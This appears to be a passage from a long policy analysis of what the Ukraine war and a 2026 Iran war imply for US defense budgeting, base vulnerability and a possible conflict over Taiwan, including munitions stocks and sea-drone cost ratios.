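Congress normally approves funds for particular programs, and the Pentagon has to ask permission before it moves large sums between them. That can take longer than a drone stays current. But O'Hanlon objects to the remedy in recent defense budgets, which he calls "ill-defined general money buckets". According to Laird, O'Hanlon objects to the process, not the total, and says such loose funding would have been unimaginable even during the much larger mobilization of the Second World War.

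His compromise is to loosen detailed congressional control over fast-changing items, such as drones and munitions, and keep it in full for large, slow programs, such as Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield for the United States. A mistake on a batch of drones costs little, and the next batch can correct it. A missile shield takes years to build, so Congress has time to examine it, and by the time a mistake shows, the country may have spent too much to turn back.

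The distinction makes sense, but "munitions" is too broad. An FPV drone may need new parts every few months, while a Patriot interceptor costs millions and changes slowly, so Congress could reasonably treat it more like Golden Dome. The battalion dispute also shows a risk of giving the Pentagon more freedom over drones, since lawmakers had to write a letter to find out why the Army had changed course. If they give up control over individual purchases, they will need prompt reports on what the Pentagon bought and how well it worked.

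### Bases within Iran's reach

None of this would protect an airfield hundreds of miles behind the front. Caitlin Talmadge and Mara Karlin address that problem in *The end of the American way of war?*, which Brookings published on June 10, 2026. Talmadge, a nonresident fellow at the Talbott Center, teaches at MIT, and Karlin is a former assistant secretary of defense. They argue that the United States has long relied on fighting from bases and ships close to the enemy, and that the Iran war has shown these are no longer safe.

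They compare Iran's attacks in 2026 with Iraq's in the Gulf War of 1991. In the earlier war, the United States gathered more than half a million troops near Iraq within a few months, and Iraq could do little about it. One Iraqi missile killed 28 Americans at a base in Saudi Arabia, but most of the others missed or were intercepted. In 2026, Iran hit more than 200 targets in seven countries, killing seven American service members and injuring over 400.

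Iran's choice of targets is stronger evidence than the total. Iran struck hangars, fuel and ammunition stores, command posts, radars and communications sites, which suggests that it had studied what American air power depends on. It kept striking after losing almost all its senior leaders in the first days. Talmadge and Karlin say that Iran damaged dozens of aircraft, including scarce radar planes and refueling tankers, some of them parked in the open in predictable places. Other counts of aircraft losses are lower, but even a few tankers can matter a great deal because fighters can't reach distant targets without refueling in the air.

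These figures don't cover the whole war. By mid-July, large-scale fighting had resumed, and the Washington Examiner's *Seven dead, 228 structures hit* (2026) had already reported 228 structures hit.

The Iran war extends the lesson of Ukraine to fixed sites such as air bases, which O'Hanlon's static-front argument doesn't exempt. An enemy can spend years planning how to hit a base that doesn't move. The United States had this weakness in the Gulf, and Ukraine has exploited it in Russia. Buzzard describes how Ukraine has disrupted Russian airfields, ammunition stores and command posts far behind the front.

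Iran, though, used ballistic and cruise missiles as well as drones, and its drones flew much farther than FPV drones can. Skill with FPV drones would not have saved the tankers. Talmadge and Karlin also concede that American air and missile defenses performed well, at a high cost, and that Iran did not stop the United States from using its forces. Their evidence shows that fighting from nearby bases has become more expensive and dangerous, but it doesn't justify the word "end" in their title.

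They want the Pentagon to move faster in spreading aircraft across more airfields and building stronger shelters, especially in Asia. They also call for more munitions, large numbers of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose), and more attack submarines, which don't depend on airfields. They note that several Gulf and European allies publicly restricted American use of their bases during the war, a problem that better-built bases wouldn't solve.

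Citing similar damage, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks why the United States should keep bases that can't support its wars. Talmadge and Karlin would repair the system. Their answer is more convincing for Asia, where distances are so great that leaving the bases would mean giving up most short-range aircraft. In the Middle East, the choice depends more on whether Washington expects to fight there again.

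Talmadge and O'Hanlon joined David Ochmanek of RAND and Christian Brose of Anduril on a defense innovation panel. FCNL's notice of the panel includes no joint findings, so it isn't evidence that the four agree on what to buy.

### Would American forces fight differently?

James Andreasen lived in Kyiv and helped bring Ukrainian drone teams to Combined Resolve, a U.S. Army exercise in Germany, in April and May 2026. In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan* (Andreasen, 2026), published by West Point's Modern War Institute in November, he argues that the exercise disproved what senior leaders often tell him, that Americans will "fight differently" from Ukraine and therefore have little to learn from it.

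About 3,500 Americans took part, most of them from an armored brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division. They attacked according to current Army doctrine, with standard jammers and counter-drone equipment. The Ukrainians, who had joined the opposing force, found the moving vehicles within minutes, partly from the dust they raised, and simulated strikes followed. The brigade lost so many vehicles that the controllers had to return them to the scenario to keep the exercise going. Andreasen credits the way the Ukrainians worked more than their drones. Specialized crews talked directly across units and shared one picture of the battlefield through Ukraine's DELTA information system.

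This challenges O'Hanlon's argument because the American brigade was maneuvering and the Ukrainians had not spent years digging in on the same ground. If drone teams can stop an armored attack after such short preparation, his exception for wars of movement may be narrower than he thinks. His support for the M1 and the XM30 also assumes that armored units can survive long enough to maneuver.

The exercise has limits as evidence. Andreasen helped organize it, expected the Americans to lose and hoped the result would push the Army to change. The training area was also bounded, so the defenders knew roughly where the attack had to come from, while O'Hanlon's argument is about an attacker who can choose among several routes. But the Ukrainians won despite artificial restrictions the organizers placed on them. The Army could test O'Hanlon's view by repeating the exercise over a much larger area,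 with the M1E3 and with drones leading the American attack.

O'Hanlon never says that America has little to learn from Ukraine, which is the argument Andreasen attacks, and he defended the battalion whose job was to learn from it. But he hasn't shown that an American brigade could do what his exception requires, and Andreasen is right that the Army should have to demonstrate that one can.

Buzzard's criticism is about the speed of learning. He describes a cycle in which an army observes the war, works out what succeeds, changes its equipment and tactics, tests the changes in training or combat, and starts again. The side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage, and Russia is learning too. He also says that older weapons such as artillery and mines still matter, particularly when bad weather grounds drones. Andreasen worked on the exercise with Security Assistance Group-Ukraine,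 a U.S. command that Buzzard has led, so their accounts are not fully independent.

Some of O'Hanlon's proposals would speed up this cycle. Flexible funding would let the Army replace a drone that no longer works, and surge capacity would let factories build the new one in large numbers. His advice on vehicles and aircraft would help less, because those programs take years and he offers no schedule for revising them as the war changes. Buzzard wants permanent arrangements for testing equipment with Ukraine, using its battlefield data and working with its forces and companies. The drone battalion was close to such an arrangement. It studied Ukrainian units, wrote its own plan for using drones and tested it in exercises, but the Army ended its drone role after it had done this once.

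## What do they think the war shows about a conflict over Taiwan?

On Taiwan, O'Hanlon talks mostly about satellites, submarines and anti-ship missiles, and hardly mentions FPV drones. Caitlin Talmadge sees more that Taiwan could copy, from both Ukraine and Iran, but she is thinking about how the Taiwanese would defend their own coast.

Taiwan's geography is very different from Ukraine's. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 to 180 kilometers across at its narrowest, according to Semenchenko, Carpenter and colleagues in *The Black Sea Blueprint for Taiwan*, a 2026 study from the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defense research group. Ordinary FPV drones can't fly that far, and many American ships and aircraft would be much farther away. China would have to carry an army across by sea and keep it supplied. Ukraine receives weapons overland from its NATO neighbors, but Semenchenko and colleagues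 expect that almost nothing could reach Taiwan for at least the first 30 days. If the United States intervened, two nuclear powers would be fighting each other directly, which has not happened in Ukraine.

Short-range drones could still matter at the beaches. Tides, mudflats and shallow water leave an invader few places and times to land, and ships lose most of their room to maneuver in the last 20 to 30 kilometers before shore. A defender who knows roughly where the enemy must land can gather drones there in advance, as both armies do along Ukraine's static front.

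### Hiding ships from Chinese missiles

Iran's precise strikes in the Gulf raise a worry about the Pacific, where China has many more missiles and better ways of finding targets. O'Hanlon doesn't accept that American ships there must be easy to find. Laird reports that O'Hanlon would jam the links from Chinese satellites, confuse China with decoys and false emissions, keep ships well offshore, and rely on submarines.

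To hit a moving ship from the mainland, China has to complete several steps, and a failure at any of them can save the ship. A satellite, aircraft or radar detects the ship and sends the data to a ground station, where analysts or software identify it. A missile unit then receives the ship's position and fires. When the missile arrives, its seeker searches for the ship.

O'Hanlon's first target is the downlink, the radio signal that carries a satellite's data to the ground. Even a delay helps, because the ship keeps moving. If its speed is v and the last sighting was a time t ago, it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

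π × (v × t)²

A ship moving at 30 knots (about 56 kilometers an hour) travels 9 kilometers in 10 minutes and 28 kilometers in 30. China would have to search about 270 square kilometers after a 10-minute delay and about 2,400, nine times as much, after a 30-minute delay.

This jamming is in one respect harder than jamming an FPV drone, because a jammer works best close to the receiver and China can put its main ground stations deep inside its own territory. It also carries a nuclear risk. Brookings' 2026 commentary *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* points out that countries use some of the same communications and surveillance systems for conventional and nuclear forces. A government that lost them might believe its nuclear weapons were under attack. Jamming is at least reversible, unlike destroying a satellite.

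Decoys make the next step, identification, harder. If China can't tell an aircraft carrier from four decoys and fires at all five equally, only a fifth of its missiles will go toward the carrier. But a decoy has to resemble a real ship on radar, on camera and in its radio signals, and move about as fast.

Distance makes ships harder for China to find. Far enough out, China can't search for them with swarms of short-range drones and has to rely on long-range reconnaissance aircraft, which are easier to notice and shoot down. But American aircraft also have to fly farther, so they need more refueling tankers, a type of aircraft that Iran managed to damage on the ground.

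O'Hanlon calls submarines "one of our great aces in the hole". Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so satellites and aerial drones can't readily find a submarine in deep water. He also doesn't expect quantum computing to make submarines easy to detect any time soon. This fits his 2018 forecast that most sensors would improve slowly.

The argument is strongest for the open ocean. The Strait is only about 60 meters deep on average, roughly half the length of an American attack submarine, so a submarine hunting landing ships there would have little room to hide. An American submarine sank the frigate *Dena* in the Iran war, but Thomas Shugart, a retired U.S. Navy submarine officer, writes in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (2026) that the frigate had little ability to hunt submarines. He expects modern warships with towed sonar, helicopters and patrol aircraft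 to protect a Chinese landing force.

According to a Hoover Institution summary of Talmadge's earlier research, basing a future fleet of very quiet nuclear submarines on Taiwan would help China threaten sea lanes in Northeast Asia. The research also covers how China might force the U.S. Navy into narrower parts of the Philippine Sea, or push Washington into attacking satellites that it would otherwise leave alone. The advantage O'Hanlon describes could therefore shrink if China took the island.

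Still, hiding is harder for the invader. An American carrier can be almost anywhere in a large part of the Pacific, while Chinese landing ships have to cross the Taiwan Strait and stop near a small number of beaches and ports.

### Would low stockpiles tempt Beijing?

In Brookings' *Why lower munitions stocks won’t undercut deterrence of China* (June 10, 2026), O'Hanlon and Michael Poznansky of the U.S. Naval War College accept that the U.S. munitions shortage is serious. Washington gave Ukraine many interceptors over four years, and American forces then fired large numbers of the same interceptors at Iranian weapons and cruise missiles at Iran. War games suggest that fighting over Taiwan could use up what is left within weeks. The other Brookings commentary estimates that about half of some offensive weapons are gone, including Tomahawk cruise missiles, along with a larger share of many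 advanced interceptors.

But they think Xi Jinping's decision would depend on much more than American inventories. Landing an army is extremely difficult. The Allies did it in the Second World War, but they controlled the nearby air and sea, and their landing ships didn't face precision-guided weapons. Xi would also have to trust a military whose leadership he has recently purged. The United States could disrupt the networks that connect Chinese sensors to missiles, the war could turn nuclear, and the economic damage would be far worse than the damage from the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz. O'Hanlon and Poznansky add that Trump's attack on Iran and seizure of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, may have convinced Beijing that he will use force despite the political risk.

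They find cases of countries exploiting a rival's distraction. Japan advanced into Southeast Asia after Germany defeated France and the Netherlands, and Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023 while Russia was tied down in Ukraine. They argue that this usually happens during long, all-consuming wars, and that the Iran war was not one for the United States. They are more worried about smaller moves, such as faster island-building in the South China Sea.

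They still want more munitions. The administration's 2027 budget request includes $52.9 billion for the most important ones, some of it in "mandatory funds" that reduce Congress's role. O'Hanlon and Poznansky accept this as an exception because there is broad agreement on the goal. Two months later, O'Hanlon proposed looser congressional control of munitions more generally.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* warns that the same shortages might lead a rival to decide that it can exhaust American stocks, as Iran did, and so neutralize the U.S. military. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command and later the guest at Brookings's event on Pacific deterrence, had already said in late 2024 that the use of Patriot interceptors in Ukraine reduced readiness in the Pacific, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s urgent air defense munitions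 crisis*. He called China the most capable potential adversary in the world.

O'Hanlon and Poznansky make a good case that a munitions shortage alone wouldn't lead Xi to start a war. But the same shortage could contribute to defeat in a war that began for other reasons. Their case also assumes Xi would be cautious when the odds are unclear, but Shugart notes that authoritarian leaders sometimes gamble on wars that don't benefit their own people.

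### Could the United States sink the invasion fleet?

O'Hanlon made a bolder claim on the August podcast. Laird quotes him as saying that the United States has enough anti-ship weapons to "sink every ship in the Chinese amphibious fleet several times over". The June article lists several kinds of weapon that American forces had not used heavily against Iran or sent to Ukraine, including anti-ship missiles, submarine torpedoes and JDAMs, short-range guided bombs that stealth aircraft could drop on ships.

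The inventories partly support him. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* identifies seven critical munitions after the Iran campaign, all for attacking land targets or for air and missile defense. In November, Park's *Munition Inventories* (2026) described some American stocks as in good shape and a few as critically short.

But some of the depleted weapons can also hit ships. According to the second Brookings commentary, these include the Tomahawk and the JASSM, a cruise missile launched from aircraft. About half of those stocks are gone, and earlier CSIS war games suggest how quickly the rest might be used. On average, American forces used about 4,000 JASSMs and 450 LRASMs, a related anti-ship missile, in three weeks. They ran out of LRASMs within a week in every game, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Run Out of Anti-Ship Missiles in a Fight With China*. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing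 the U.S. Indo-Pacific Munitions System* also considers stocks of heavyweight torpedoes "almost certainly insufficient", even though these weapons have gone largely unused.

A count of weapons also leaves out what happens between the storeroom and the target. Suppose the United States has enough weapons to sink the fleet R times if every one works. Let a be the share whose launchers survive and get within range, b the share aimed at real ships instead of decoys, and c the share that get past the ships' defenses. If civilian vessels multiply the number of targets by g, the share of the fleet that the weapons could sink is

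(R × a × b × c) / g

With invented but plausible numbers, R might be 4, a and c one-half, and b three-quarters. Weapons that, on paper, could sink the navy's amphibious fleet four times over would then sink three-quarters of it. If civilian ships doubled the number of targets, the same weapons would sink three-eighths of the combined fleet. Even that might wreck an invasion, because the surviving ships would have to keep bringing supplies across. O'Hanlon could therefore be right about the outcome but overstate the margin.

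China has prepared to reduce the first share, a, by attacking launchers and bases. It has 550 intermediate-range and 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles, according to Pentagon figures cited by Shugart. Over about a decade, the U.S. Air Force built 22 hardened aircraft shelters at its bases in the region, while China built more than 400 at its own. American bases in Japan, the Philippines and Guam are highly vulnerable to missiles and drones, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. Submarines and long-range bombers would be less exposed, but they have to return to base to reload.

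The civilian ships are a more direct problem for O'Hanlon's argument, because he spoke only of the amphibious fleet. China has modified ferries to launch armored vehicles that swim ashore, and has built floating bridges for unloading where there is no port. Army Recognition's *China Converts Civilian Fleet into Wartime Force to Support Rapid Taiwan Invasion* reported that Reuters had used satellite images and ship-tracking data to show ferries and cargo ships rehearsing landings on a beach in Guangdong. Civilian landing craft alone could carry several times as much to the beaches as China's traditional landing ships, according to CSIS's *China’s Use of Civilian Landing Craft*. These vessels should be easier to sink than warships, but there are many of them, and firing long-range missiles at small barges would leave fewer for large ships.

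### Taiwan's own defenses

In August 2026, after a week of meetings in Taiwan, Talmadge discussed what the island could do for itself. She spoke with Jonathan Czin and Ryan Hass, who work at Brookings's China center, not the Talbott Center. In *How secure is Taiwan?* (Czin and Hass 2026), she rejected a common complaint in Washington that Taiwan doesn't understand its danger. She said Taiwan's specialists had studied how a technologically skilled country with a strong will to fight could hold a great power to a stalemate, as Ukraine has.

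Talmadge also found Iran's example encouraging, though she called it impolitic to say so. Iran had developed its own missiles, drones and mines, and after losing its navy and air force, it used them to hold off the United States. Like Iran, Taiwan has many engineers and faces a nuclear-armed opponent. She thinks that if Taiwan visibly built similar weapons, Xi would see how much he could lose by invading. But Iran is a huge country that nobody was trying to occupy, so its survival doesn't show how well these weapons would work against an amphibious landing.

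The war was also bad news for Taiwan, because American forces rely heavily on fixed bases in the western Pacific and China's missiles are better than Iran's.

Taiwan has been slow to buy the drones that Talmadge recommends. Its legislature funded much of a special defense budget but left out long-term domestic drone production. Taiwan also wants to avoid Chinese parts, and Czin said doing so would make its drones expensive. He added that Taiwan also needs a war plan and troops who know how to use drones together, which are harder to get than the hardware.

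Shugart calculates that Ukraine, at its planned 2026 rate, would build Taiwan's proposed five-year total of drones in 10 or 11 days. Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 drones over five years, while Ukraine planned to build 7 million in 2026, or about 19,000 a day. Taiwan could concentrate its drones on the few stretches of coast where an army could land, and it might fight for weeks instead of years. But it would have to start with nearly everything it needed, because a blockade would cut off parts for new drones.

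There may be some time to catch up. Czin said Xi's purges may have removed up to 53 percent of the high command, and he expects Xi to reconsider his Taiwan policy in 2028, after the island's elections. Talmadge thinks it could take longer to rebuild an officer corps able to run an operation as complex as an invasion. Both were more concerned than many in Washington about pressure short of invasion, including Chinese coast guard patrols off Taiwan's eastern coast. Stored food and fuel could matter as much as drones against a blockade.

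### What Ukraine's sea drones would cost

Ukraine's most relevant experience for Taiwan may be in the Black Sea, where it used explosive boats against a much stronger navy. Its engineers converted a fishing boat into a sea drone in May 2022. By early 2024, boats costing about $270,000 were sinking Russian warships worth $60 million to $70 million, according to *Ukraine knows the secret to defending Taiwan* (Buchatskiy and Montgomery, 2026). Writing in the Washington Post, Catarina Buchatskiy, the Snake Island Institute's director of analytics, and Mark Montgomery, a retired U.S. rear admiral, presented the boats as a model for Taiwan.

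One boat for one ship would be a ratio of between 222 and 259 to 1. But Ukraine often sends 10 or more boats on a mission. When it sank the corvette *Ivanovets* in February 2024, four of the 10 boats drew fire while the other six attacked. Semenchenko and colleagues say that Ukraine has considered losses of 40 to 50 percent acceptable, and some attacks failed completely. If each attack uses n boats costing C each, and a share s of the attacks sinks a ship worth V, the ratio is

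(V × s) / (n × C)

The table uses a ship worth $65 million and counts every boat sent as lost, which is pessimistic because some return. StrategyPage's *Taiwanese Defense Drones Against Chinese Attack* (2026) reports that Taiwan is paying $750,000 for each of 1,350 SeaShark boats, and the table's last row uses that price.

| Assumption | Cost of boats per sinking | Ship's value compared with the boats |
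|---|---|---|
| One $270,000 boat sinks one ship | $270,000 | about 240 to 1 |
| Ten boats per sinking | $2.7 million | about 24 to 1 |
| Ten boats per attack, one attack in three succeeds | $8.1 million | about 8 to 1 |
| The same, with $750,000 boats | $22.5 million | about 3 to 1 |

The boats are still a bargain in the last row. A large amphibious assault ship is worth far more than a corvette, and a civilian landing craft is worth much less. In any case, Taiwan would probably run out of boats before money. At 30 boats per sinking, 1,350 boats would sink 45 ships, assuming Chinese missiles destroyed none of the boats in storage.

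Semenchenko and colleagues want Taiwan to store thousands of drone boats in scattered, protected sites, and they expect Chinese escorts to destroy more than half of some waves. Ukraine had time to recover from its mistakes, but Taiwan might have only weeks. Ukraine's first mission with one early model failed when the boats lost their Starlink connection, and later versions carried a backup satellite antenna. Ukraine sent a new version into combat about every six months.

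Rough water in the Taiwan Strait could help drone boats as well as hinder them. On a calm sea, aircraft can see a boat's wake from far away, while waves and darkness help conceal it. The researchers see the boats mainly as a way to delay an invasion, which is a more realistic goal than destroying the fleet. A few hits among ships waiting to unload could make them miss the tide and leave the troops ashore without supplies.

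### Cheap drones for both sides

Analysts also disagree about how much American forces should rely on cheap drones in the Pacific. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that AI-enabled drones are a poor basis for U.S. defense against China. Distance is one reason for caution. A drone that has to fly a thousand kilometers needs more fuel and a larger body, which brings its cost closer to a missile's. If it loses its link on the way, its software also has to find a moving ship in a large area of sea, which is much harder than steering the final approach to a vehicle the pilot has already marked.

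Doshi, Dumbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Ammo*, a Council on Foreign Relations report from August, want the Pentagon to buy cheap drones, sensors and missiles on a large scale within two years. Unlike O'Hanlon, they believe the United States is "increasingly ill-equipped" to deter China. They favor cheap weapons mainly because submarines, fighters and advanced missiles take so long to build that extra orders now couldn't provide enough to defeat an attack in the next two years. They would still combine cheap weapons with advanced ones, so that submarines could attack the most valuable ships while cheaper weapons forced the escorts to use up their interceptors.

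China can do the same to American forces. According to Asia Times, a report from the Center for a New American Security warned that Chinese drone swarms could overwhelm even dispersed U.S. units unless those units had many more counter-drone weapons. Talmadge and Karlin propose dispersal as one of the main remedies for vulnerable air bases, so each smaller base would also need defenses.

The Chinese military has also been studying the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar 2026), published by CSIS in October, describes how the military turns Chinese analysts' findings about the drone war into changes in training, purchases, equipment and force structure. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Autonomous Battlefield*, the military has relied heavily on drones in simulated attacks across the Strait, including for precision-guided airdrops to support a landing. Defense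 One (2024) also linked the war to China's decision that April to split its Strategic Support Force into separate forces for space, cyber operations and information. China had other reasons to reorganize, so it is hard to know how much the war contributed.

China is by far the world's largest drone manufacturer, so it can put what it learns from the war into production faster than Taiwan can. But its forces haven't had to use these weapons against an enemy that keeps adapting, as Ukraine and Russia both do every few months.
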